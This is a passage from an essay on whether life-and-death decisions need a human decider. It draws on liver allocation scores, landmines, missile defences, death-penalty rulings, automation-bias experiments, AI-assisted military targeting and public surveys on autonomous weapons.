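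People still make several of the decisions. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that doctors decide who joins the list and whether a liver is good enough for the patient the computer has named. The computer handles only livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of the total. When a donor's heart has stopped, doctors at the nearest centre still choose the recipient. But when the computer offers a liver, no human compares the patient who gets it with the patients who don't. A doctor can turn the liver down but cannot pass it to someone who seems to need it more.

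Humans also chose the score's goal. They could have put the sickest patients first, or those who would live longest after a transplant, and the British Liver Trust points out that these goals would pick different people. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, simulated who would have received past livers under each goal and under a combination of the two. The health service adopted the combination, which ranks patients by how much longer they are estimated to live with a transplant than without one.

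The difficulty is that the estimate stops at five years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from several patient groups, complains that this understates the benefit to younger people. Two invented patients show how:

| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years with one | Real gain | Gain the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 2 | 40 | 38 | 3 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 15 | 14 | 4 |

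The younger patient would gain far more life, but the score counts only the first five years, so it ranks the older patient first. PSC Support quotes research which found that some older patients who were not ill enough to join the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with very urgent disease.

A review of the scheme has since recommended leaving age out of the score. PSC Support welcomes this in its *Response to the NLOS Review* on behalf of people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* reports that the review is complete and that work to implement it is beginning. Dropping age may not be enough, though, because a score that counts benefit only up to five years would still ignore most of what a young patient stands to gain.

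A similar dispute over hearts led the health service to announce on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The old rule put children behind adults, and doctors and families had protested that children were waiting five times as long.

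The patient groups wanted experts to check the calculation, the health service to explain it, and the score to take account of how badly people live while they wait for a liver. All of these demands concern the rule decision. The groups did not ask for doctors to choose each recipient again, or say that it was degrading for a computer to rank patients. Their silence is some evidence that they did not find it degrading, since they complained openly about several other aspects of the scheme. It is not conclusive, because they were responding to a review of a scheme that already existed.

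One advantage of the score over the Seattle committee is that anyone with the formula can run it on thousands of patients and see whom it favours. But a score can also include judgements like the committee's. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers whether predictions about patients' behaviour should count when hospitals allocate livers. Such predictions might save lives, but they could also bring back judgements about who leads a respectable life.

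The United States leaves more room for human judgement about individuals. A computer works out how urgently each patient needs a liver. Doctors don't decide every case, but if a hospital thinks the result misrepresents a patient's condition, it can ask a board of transplant doctors for an exception, as OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS* explains.

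### Mines and missile defences

Using landmines is the oldest practice in war that does without a human decider. Sparrow puts the landmine at the simplest end of a scale of autonomy, since it "decides" to explode when something presses on a sensor.

Most states have banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, which covers mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or touching them. A soldier may still use a Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls, by watching the road and firing it by hand, but fitting the same mine with a tripwire is illegal. The treaty seems at first to support the human-decider requirement, because the Claymore's legality depends on whether a human makes the case decision.

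But the Mine Ban Treaty leaves anti-vehicle mines legal, even though a passing truck sets them off and may have people in it. Its preamble explains the ban by the number of civilians, many of them children, whom mines kill and maim, often years after a war, which is an objection to how mines perform. The ban is also not secure. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

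Phalanx has attracted far less opposition. It is a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Saxton reported in 2016 that more than 30 countries used human-supervised weapons of this sort as a last defence against missiles and rockets. Sparrow calls Phalanx automatic rather than autonomous. He reserves "autonomous" for weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, it is somewhat uncertain what they will attack and why.

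Phalanx is weaker evidence against requiring a human decider than it seems, because shooting down a missile protects the ship's crew without killing anyone. In 1996, however, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected and survived. Navies kept the gun after this accident, which suggests that they accept some risk of killing a person by mistake to protect a ship, but doesn't show that they would let the gun target people.

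### Courts that insist on an individual decision

The best evidence for the requirement comes from death sentences. James Woodson was in a car outside a North Carolina shop when another man shot the cashier during a robbery. Woodson said the shooter had hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along. Two of the other robbers, one of whom had gone into the shop, pleaded guilty to lesser crimes and testified for the prosecution. Woodson refused to plead guilty, and the jury convicted him of first-degree murder, for which state law required a death sentence. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Subject of Famous Supreme Court Decision Has Made a New Life* notes that the jury could not take his minor role into account.

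In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a mandatory death sentence. Three justices wrote the main opinion, two more agreed with the result because they thought the death penalty always unconstitutional, and four dissented. The three justices argued that the mandatory law hid the jury's discretion without really removing it, because American juries had long refused to convict plainly guilty people if a conviction meant certain death. They also objected that the law treated everyone convicted of the crime as part of a "faceless, undifferentiated mass" and left no room for compassion.

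The justices said that the constitution requires a court to consider the individual before imposing a death sentence, whereas doing so for a prison sentence is usually just good policy. They reasoned that death differs in kind from prison, however long the term.

The justices in this case reasoned from the gravity of death to a conclusion about how courts must decide whether to impose it. They were not thinking about machines, so their reasoning passes the tests for circularity that some other versions of the argument from gravity fail. The premise of moral gravity independently supports their conclusion, because it explains why a procedure that is optional for other punishments is compulsory for this one.

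The justices also inferred that a death sentence has to be more reliable than other sentences. The case for accurate machines rests on the same premise, so the opinion gives some support to both sides. The justices did not trust human discretion by itself, either. Four years earlier, the Court had struck down death penalty laws because they gave juries no standards to follow.

*Woodson* left open whether a state could require death for a very narrow class of murderers, such as prisoners already serving life. India had such a law until its Supreme Court struck it down in *Mithu v. Punjab* (1983, reproduced on Indian Kanoon). The chief justice imagined a prisoner who kills a warder after months of torture and starvation, and another whose life sentence was for forgery. Under the law, both would have been hanged without a chance to explain why they should live. The chief justice called this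 a "computerised sentence of death" and complained that no scientific data supported it.

A second judge, Chinnappa Reddy, wrote that death is so final and irrevocable that no fair law can impose it "without involvement of the judicial mind". This comes closer than *Woodson* to saying that gravity requires a human. But Reddy was contrasting a judge, who hears the case, with a legislature that had fixed the sentence in advance. In 1983 only a human judge could have weighed the prisoner's circumstances, so Reddy had no reason to say whether the judge must be human.

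The jury in *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985) did consider the individual. Bobby Caldwell had killed a shopkeeper in a robbery, and his lawyers told the jurors that his life was in their hands. The prosecutor called this unfair and told them that their decision was not final, because the state's highest court would review it. The judge agreed with the prosecutor in front of the jury. The U.S. Supreme Court vacated the death sentence, holding that a jury must recognise "the gravity of its task" and not believe that the responsibility lies elsewhere.

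Most of its reasons concerned bias:

- An appeal court never sees the defendant, presumes that the jury was right and cannot show mercy, so it would probably not correct a mistaken sentence.
- Jurors who doubted that Caldwell deserved to die might vote for death anyway to express their disapproval, trusting the higher court to save him.
- Only a death sentence would go to review, so jurors who wanted someone else to decide would have to choose death.

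A court could meet these objections by telling jurors the truth about appeals. Justice O'Connor, whose vote was needed for the majority, stressed that the prosecutor's remarks were misleading and thought accurate information would be acceptable. But the Court also feared that a man might be executed even though nobody had determined that he should be. That concern would remain even if the sentence happened to be correct. It also applies when a judge thinks a program decides, while the program's makers think the judge does.

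None of the three cases involved a machine. *Woodson* and *Mithu* were about fixed rules that ignored the individual, and *Caldwell* was about jurors who might not feel responsible because they had been misled. Whether jurors feel responsible when nobody misleads them is a separate question.

### What separates the cases

Four features might explain why we accept some of these practices and reject others.

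| Practice | Killing or saving | Who is affected | Consent | Do humans set the rule? | Widely accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Saving | A named patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment lottery | Saving some and not others | Named patients | To taking part | Yes | Partly |
| Liver score | Saving some and not others | Named patients | To the transplant, hardly to the ranking | Yes | Yes, but people dispute the formula |
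| Phalanx | Saving the crew, and rarely killing | Whatever approaches | From the crew only | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mine | Killing | Whoever turns up | No | Yes | No, in most states |
| Mandatory death sentence | Killing | A named defendant | No | Yes | No, in the US and India |

Humans set the rule in every row, so that cannot explain the differences between rows. The comparison does suggest that having humans set the rule is not enough to make a killing acceptable.

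Consent explains part of the pattern. It makes the defibrillator easy to accept, but patients who need a liver have no other list to join, and few could explain how the score works.

Whether the person is known in advance matters differently from one practice to another. A mine is troubling because the soldier who lays it cannot know who will set it off. Mandatory death sentences trouble us for another reason, which is that the court knows who will die but must ignore what it knows about them. Yet the score used to allocate livers for transplant also ranks named people, and we accept it.

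The difference between killing and saving best fits these practices. When the aim is to save someone, people mostly let a rule, a lottery or a device decide the individual case, even if others die as a result. They object much more when the outcome is a killing. But armies have long fired artillery at soldiers they could not see, and few people think this as bad as hanging a prisoner without a hearing. Unlike a soldier in a trench, who is still fighting, the prisoner is helpless, and officials have time to consider his case.

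A narrower requirement would fit these judgements better: nobody may deliberately kill a particular person in their power unless someone who could have spared that person has considered the case. This covers executions, but not missile defences or liver allocation, where nobody kills the patient who misses out. It also rarely applies to autonomous weapons in battle, because enemy soldiers are not normally in the attacker's power. When they are, because they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, the law already forbids killing them, whoever decides.

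This requirement leaves open whether the "someone" has to be human. *Woodson* requires compassion and attention to the person's history, and a program might be able to weigh that history. If it still could not show compassion, the objection would be that it doesn't understand what it is doing, which is the argument from understanding again.

### Could the practices be wrong?

A practice can be common and still be wrong. According to *Woodson*, every American state had mandatory death sentences in 1791. A defender of the human-decider requirement could say that we are making a similar mistake by using scores to allocate donor livers, and that later generations will be ashamed of it.

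Whether a practice is good evidence of what is right depends on why people follow it. Armies use mines because they are cheap and work when nobody is there, so their use is little evidence that killing without a human decider is right. The jurors who refused to convict under mandatory death penalty laws are better evidence, because they had heard the case and seen the defendant, and had nothing to gain by letting a murderer escape death. But they were responding to harsh laws in one country, and Singapore still has mandatory death sentences for some crimes.

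The liver score is the hardest practice for a defender to dismiss. Unlike in an emergency that calls for a defibrillator, doctors have time to choose who receives a liver, and they used to do so. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* explains that the health service replaced their choice with a calculation because it expected more people to live. PSC Support criticizes the score but accepts that fewer people have died waiting since the change. Some of the improvement may come from sharing livers across the whole country, which began at the same time. But a defender who wants doctors to choose again should be prepared for more patients to die waiting.

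## Do human deciders carry the weight?

Anyone who wants doctors to choose liver recipients again expects them to bring something a formula lacks. For Susienka, this is a willingness to accept each decision as one's own; for Skerker and colleagues, a grasp of what death means; and for Heyns, the possibility of mercy. But increasingly, a program recommends a decision and a doctor or an officer approves it.

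### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was randomly right or wrong, and the cadet could change their answer.

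On the easier pictures, cadets who got wrong advice from the algorithm switched to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both figures adjust for differences such as sex and knowledge of AI. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries who did the same task. It found that people who know a little about AI rely on it too much, while those who know least are slightly too wary.

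The cadets' results are encouraging for anyone who wants a human in the loop, but the conditions were favorable. The cadets had a guide to check the aircraft against, and they committed to an answer before hearing the machine's. An officer who opens a file already marked as a target may have neither advantage.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials counted is close to the number of all easy trials with an algorithm. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the algorithm merely agreed with a correct first answer. Still, ignoring a machine can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

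People do much worse when they can't check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had 135 people play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which of the two it showed. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants decided whether to fire.

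The participants' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time. They had been reminded that mistakes could kill children, but when the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases and their accuracy fell to 54 per cent, hardly better than chance.

The participants had some reason to listen to the robot, since they doubted their own memory and nobody had told them it was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues also say that the task does not model real targeting. A more hopeful finding is that participants who first thought they had seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who thought they had seen enemies. The prospect of killing seems to have made them somewhat more careful.

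### Doctors and their advisers

Training does not reliably solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and was free to consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. Their reasoning scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted the AI.

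Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

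| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the invented ventilator example, a reviewing doctor had to catch about half of the program's errors to break even. Even the most experienced radiologists here caught a smaller share, though a real product may make errors that are easier or harder to spot. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argues that once AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together.

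Results from ordinary practice are less clear. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes on patients with and without a chatbot's assessment, and found no detectable difference. This suggests the specialists weren't simply copying the assessments. But the study didn't plant errors in them, so it can't show what the specialists would have done with bad advice.

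Better design can make reviewers more careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, again planted errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw the AI's general accuracy on tests and a traffic light showing how reliable its advice was in each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The traffic light averaged ratings from three language models, so the doctors supervised one machine better because signals from other machines showed them where to look. This is good for patients but makes the final judgement less clearly the doctor's own.

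### Twenty seconds

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, one source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. This check would catch few of the system's errors. Abraham reported that the army knew the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

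According to The Conversation, the army replied that analysts must conduct "independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. It also said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence in a target that the commanders' rules required.

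Neither one source's account of their own habits nor an official requirement can show what officers generally did. An officer may spend 20 seconds on a check that the rules describe as independent. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible and asks whether anyone vets a target between the machine's first look and the strike. If Kahn and colleagues are right, much depended on a rule decision, in which commanders set the level of certainty required.

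The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 moved much faster than earlier campaigns. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform for finding targets and planning attacks. In Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, the researcher Jessica Dorsey points out that the coalition against Islamic State took six months to carry out about 2,000 strikes, while the United States carried out that many in Iran in four days.

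A spokesman for US Central Command said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster" (NDTV, *'Let AI Do It'*). The Pentagon declined to comment on how Maven had performed (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026). Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

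There seem to be no published approval times for Iran, and they can't be calculated from the number of strikes alone, because many officers work at once and planners may have chosen some targets months earlier. The time available for each decision also depends on staffing as well as pace. Newsbeast reports that Frank Whitworth, the director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, described the goal as 1,000 good decisions an hour on which targets to select or dismiss. At that pace, 100 people sharing the work would have six minutes for each decision, and 20 people would have 72 seconds. A team of 20 is plausible, because Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

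### Jurors and executioners

People also hand off responsibility when they have plenty of time, so hurry can't explain everything. Beginning in the early 1990s, researchers on the Capital Jury Project interviewed 1,198 jurors from 353 death penalty trials in 14 American states. William Bowers and Wanda Foglia summarised the results in *Still Singularly Agonizing* (2003). Asked who was most responsible for the defendant's punishment, about half of the jurors named the defendant, about a third named the law, and fewer than a fifth named the jury or its individual members.

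More than two in five jurors wrongly believed that the law required a death sentence if the murder was especially heinous. About half said they had decided on the punishment before the sentencing hearing, where the defence presents the defendant's history. These jurors could still have changed their minds, but the individual consideration that *Woodson* requires came after they thought they knew the answer. Many jurors evidently conclude that the responsibility lies elsewhere, even though *Caldwell* forbids prosecutors to tell them so.

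The ranking question may exaggerate this. A juror can think the murderer is most responsible for the sentence and still feel the weight of having voted for it. Many of the jurors also said the trial had upset them, which would be odd if they felt they had merely applied a rule.

Those who carry out the sentence distance themselves too. For *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo surveyed staff at prisons in three southern states. "Moral disengagement" is Bandura's term for the ways people avoid reproaching themselves for something they would normally think wrong. The researchers compared execution teams, teams that support the families of the victim and the prisoner, and guards who play no part in executions.

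They measured eight forms of disengagement. Members of the execution teams were the most likely to justify executions on moral, social and economic grounds, to deny personal responsibility, and to see the condemned as less than human. Support teams rejected these attitudes most strongly. The comparison doesn't show whether the work produces the attitudes or attracts people who already hold them.

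Prisons sometimes build this distance into the procedure. Utah's firing squads have used five rifles, one loaded with a blank, so that no shooter can be certain of having fired a fatal shot. This is humane towards the shooters, and it makes sense only if killing weighs on them. But such distance also lets an executioner hold the jury responsible, and lets the jury hold the law responsible, until no one regards the death as their own decision. Susienka feared that delegating to AI would have this effect, but it can also happen when humans carry out every step.

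### The moral crumple zone

A person who has little influence over a decision may still get the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term she explained at length in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

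One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots responded wrongly. But the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they had to take over at the worst moment.

A 2018 death in Arizona also fits the pattern. An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path, and Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever the software was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The driver deserved some blame, but it is hard to believe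 that she deserved so much more of it than the company that designed the test.

Karen Yeung borrowed Elish's term to warn about people who supervise AI with "only partial control" of the system. Susienka takes up the warning and adds that supervisors would override the machine more often only if their incentives changed, and that this would probably conflict with the efficiency the institution bought the machine for.

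For anyone who mainly wants someone to answer for the decision, a human who decides in name only can be worse than none. If a hospital openly lets a program allocate ventilators, a grieving family knows to question the committee that adopted it. But if a doctor only glances at each result before signing it, the committee can point to the doctor, who can explain very little.

### What a real decision needs

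None of this refutes the claim that people are owed a human decision. Surgeons sometimes rush patients through consent forms, and patients are still owed a proper explanation. But the evidence does show that putting a human at the end of the process doesn't ensure that anyone gets what the defenders say they are owed. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, asks that officers who use AI have enough time, an awareness of the system's limits, and the ability to assess and compare its proposals critically. Asaro asked for something similar. Adding the freedom to say no gives four conditions:

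- The person has time to think about this case, including time to look for a reason against the recommendation.
- The person has information that doesn't come only from the machine, and knows how the machine tends to fail.
- The person can refuse, and the refusal stops the killing or changes who gets the treatment.
- The person won't suffer for an honest refusal, even one that turns out to be mistaken.

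The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an officer rejects a recommended target, and the man later kills three soldiers. The officer alone will have to explain the refusal. An officer who approves a target who turns out to be a schoolteacher can at least say that the system recommended it and that procedure was followed. If approving is always safer for the officer, a formal power to refuse will give little protection to people like the schoolteacher.

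Jurors in capital cases come close to meeting all four conditions. They have days or weeks, they hear both sides, a single juror can often prevent a death sentence, and nobody may punish them for their vote. Yet most of them ranked the defendant or the law as more responsible than themselves. So the conditions make a real decision possible but don't guarantee one, because no procedure can force a person to feel responsible for a decision.

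This matters more for some defences than for others. Susienka's requires that someone accept the decision, so a juror who merely thinks the law demands death has not given the defendant what she describes. Skerker and colleagues require a capacity to understand death, which both the juror and the officer with 20 seconds have. But they also rely on the officer choosing the target and being able to grapple with what that means, and someone who only confirms that a target is male has chosen little.

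### How much human killing would fail?

If the four conditions were applied strictly, much of the killing that most people accept would be wrong. An artillery crew rarely knows who is at the coordinates it fires at. A soldier who meets an enemy in a doorway has no time to think. Few soldiers meet the fourth condition, because they can be imprisoned for refusing a lawful order or, under American military law, even executed in wartime.

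Defenders of the argument could accept this result, which Asaro's standard already implies. But the argument would then oppose most modern warfare, not just the use of machines, and many governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons would not accept it.

They have a better answer for the soldier in the doorway. The enemy has left the soldier no time to think, and we can excuse a person for failing to deliberate when deliberating would be fatal. An army that tells its analysts to get through hundreds of names a day has itself created the shortage of time. This distinction doesn't depend on machines, and it would also have applied to an officer in 1944 who signed long lists of targets typed by clerks.

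The fourth condition can also be relaxed without being abandoned. An army can protect soldiers who hold fire because they believe the person in their sights is a child, without letting soldiers ignore any order they dislike. The law of war already gives this some support, since it requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

The artillery crew is a harder case, as Leveringhaus's comparison with the mortar suggested. If the crew's officers need only good reason to think that the people in the area are soldiers, an officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a well-observed area with no civilians may meet the same standard.

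## What public intuitions respond to

Even if the officers behind an artillery barrage and an autonomous weapon meet the same standard, many people will feel the autonomous weapon is worse. A 2015 paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research called this feeling "an instinctual revulsion". In December 2018 Ipsos polled people in 26 countries about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019) reports that 61 per cent opposed them and 22 per cent supported them. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign that commissioned the poll.

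Defenders of the human-decider requirement can take public opposition to autonomous weapons as a sign that people already accept the requirement. But people might oppose these weapons because they expect them to kill the wrong people. Researchers could test this by telling people that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a human and seeing whether their objection fades.

### The same outcome from a different decider

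*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, reports a series of experiments with Americans and Canadians recruited online. In most of them, some participants read about a human making a decision and others read about a machine making the same decision. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for the human or machine to make it.

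| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to operate on an injured child, who then dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same operation, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike (average of a good and a bad result) | 3.53 | 1.90 |

The gap is about as large for parole as for driving, although a parole board does not normally decide whether anyone lives. This counts against the view that people are reacting to the special gravity of death. However, the experiments differed in other ways, and Bigman and Gray did not test decisions with no moral importance.

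Participants preferred the doctor even when the operation succeeded, which suggests that they cared about more than the result. But one success is weak evidence of how often a machine gets things wrong. Participants may have thought that relying on the computer was a gamble, like driving drunk, which is wrong even if the driver gets home safely.

In their last experiment, Bigman and Gray told participants the success rates of the doctor and the computer. When both rates were 75 per cent, only 7 per cent chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 per cent chose the computer. The other 28 per cent chose the doctor, who failed five times as often.

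Even a faint preference for human decisions could explain the 7 per cent, because the two options had the same success rate. To measure how strong the preference is, we have to ask how many extra failures people would accept to have a human decide. Most of these participants would not accept a success rate 20 percentage points lower.

Another version of the experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Each participant rated only one decider, after reading that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average. The computer with a 95 per cent success rate scored 2.63 and the average doctor 2.94, a difference that could be due to chance. But the success rate made no reliable difference to the doctor's ratings either, and hardly anyone thinks a doctor's skill is irrelevant. People may pay little attention to a success rate unless they have to choose between two deciders.

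Bigman and Gray also looked for ways to reduce the aversion. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions made no reliable difference. Limiting it to advice worked better. Out of 100 people, 64 wanted a doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted a doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think a moral decision requires a mind that can both think and feel. In most of the experiments, participants' ratings of the machine's mind statistically accounted for much of the gap. They also described a human colonel who decides on a drone strike. Participants rated him about half a point lower if the description gave him little ability to think, and about as much lower if it gave him little ability to feel. So people seem to react at least partly to missing capacities, which a human can lack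 too. This is a better fit for the argument that a decider must understand death than for a rule in favour of humans as such.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz credits a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter as the starting point for his experiment on Americans' attitudes. Carpenter summarises the experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Among respondents given no further information, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Opposition was weaker among respondents asked to assume that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual".

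This matters in law because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate it. Horowitz thought it was too early to conclude that from public opposition.

Carpenter objects that Horowitz described only the weapons' advantages and included no version in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. She compares his method with surveys that ask people to assume torture would stop a ticking bomb. Some people accept torture under that assumption, but this does not show there is no moral norm against it.

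Carpenter is right that such questions do not measure what the public currently thinks, but learning what a reaction depends on requires varying the facts. The bigger problem is that Horowitz varied the benefits to American soldiers, not the danger to civilians. People who drop their objection when their own side gains may still believe that they are compromising a principle. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a similar shift, from 30 per cent support for developing AI for war to 45 per cent if adversaries were developing it too.

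Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, varied the danger to civilians. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated force preparing to strike a suspected Boko Haram training camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one that chooses the target itself. Participants read different information about how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents, then said which drone they preferred.

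| What participants read about mistakes | Share who chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones make them equally often | About 13% |
| The piloted drone makes them somewhat more often | About 61% |
| The piloted drone makes them much more often | About 66% |

Rosendorf and colleagues report the 7 per cent directly, and the other shares are estimates from their odds ratios. The rise from 7 to 13 per cent suggests that some people had assumed the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one.

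Even with that assumption corrected, about 87 per cent still chose a pilot when the risks were equal. But a modest difference in risk changed most people's choice. These people seem to treat a human decider as a tie-breaker, which they give up when it would lead to more civilian deaths, so they do not accept the human-decider requirement.

About a third of respondents chose the pilot even when the piloted drone was much more dangerous to civilians. A large safety advantage for the autonomous drone persuaded only a few more people than a small one did, as one would expect if the rest objected on principle. They may also have doubted the figures, since a sentence in a survey may not change the mind of someone who believes that no computer can recognise a civilian.

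Accountability did not explain the preference either. Rosendorf and colleagues told some participants in the equal-risk version that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians, and this made no significant difference to their choice.

Most of these experiments had American participants, and scenarios about terrorists may make people more willing to approve a strike. The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about mistakes. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect.

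Attitudes to courts may follow a similar pattern. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans consider human judges fairer than AI judges, but this seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on whether the judge understood the person in court. Giving people a hearing before the AI judge and making its decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap. Rosendorf and colleagues cite research in which patients preferred doctors because they thought an algorithm would overlook their particular circumstances, which is also partly a worry about performance.

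People who are told that a human and a machine make equally many mistakes may still expect them to reason differently about morality. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett studied 2,604 people's views of machines that give moral advice. Participants expected the machines to be more utilitarian than human advisers, meaning readier to do whatever produces the best total result, and they distrusted advisers who reason this way. Someone could therefore accept that a hospital's program predicts survival as well as a doctor does and still fear that it would sacrifice a patient the doctor would protect.

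### Killing and automation

If people object specifically to machines making life-and-death decisions, they should mind automation more when it involves killing. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examined this in a survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Three contributed to killing, such as finding targets for air strikes, and three did not, such as recommending evacuation routes. In each group, one use left the decisions to people and another had the AI act by itself.

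People in every country gave lower ratings to uses that involved killing. Ratings also fell as automation increased, and the drop from human supervision to full autonomy was larger when the AI would kill. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country.

The human-decider requirement predicts this pattern. But "revulsion" seems too strong, because even that system's average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Jungherr and colleagues expect people to object more to an offensive weapon.

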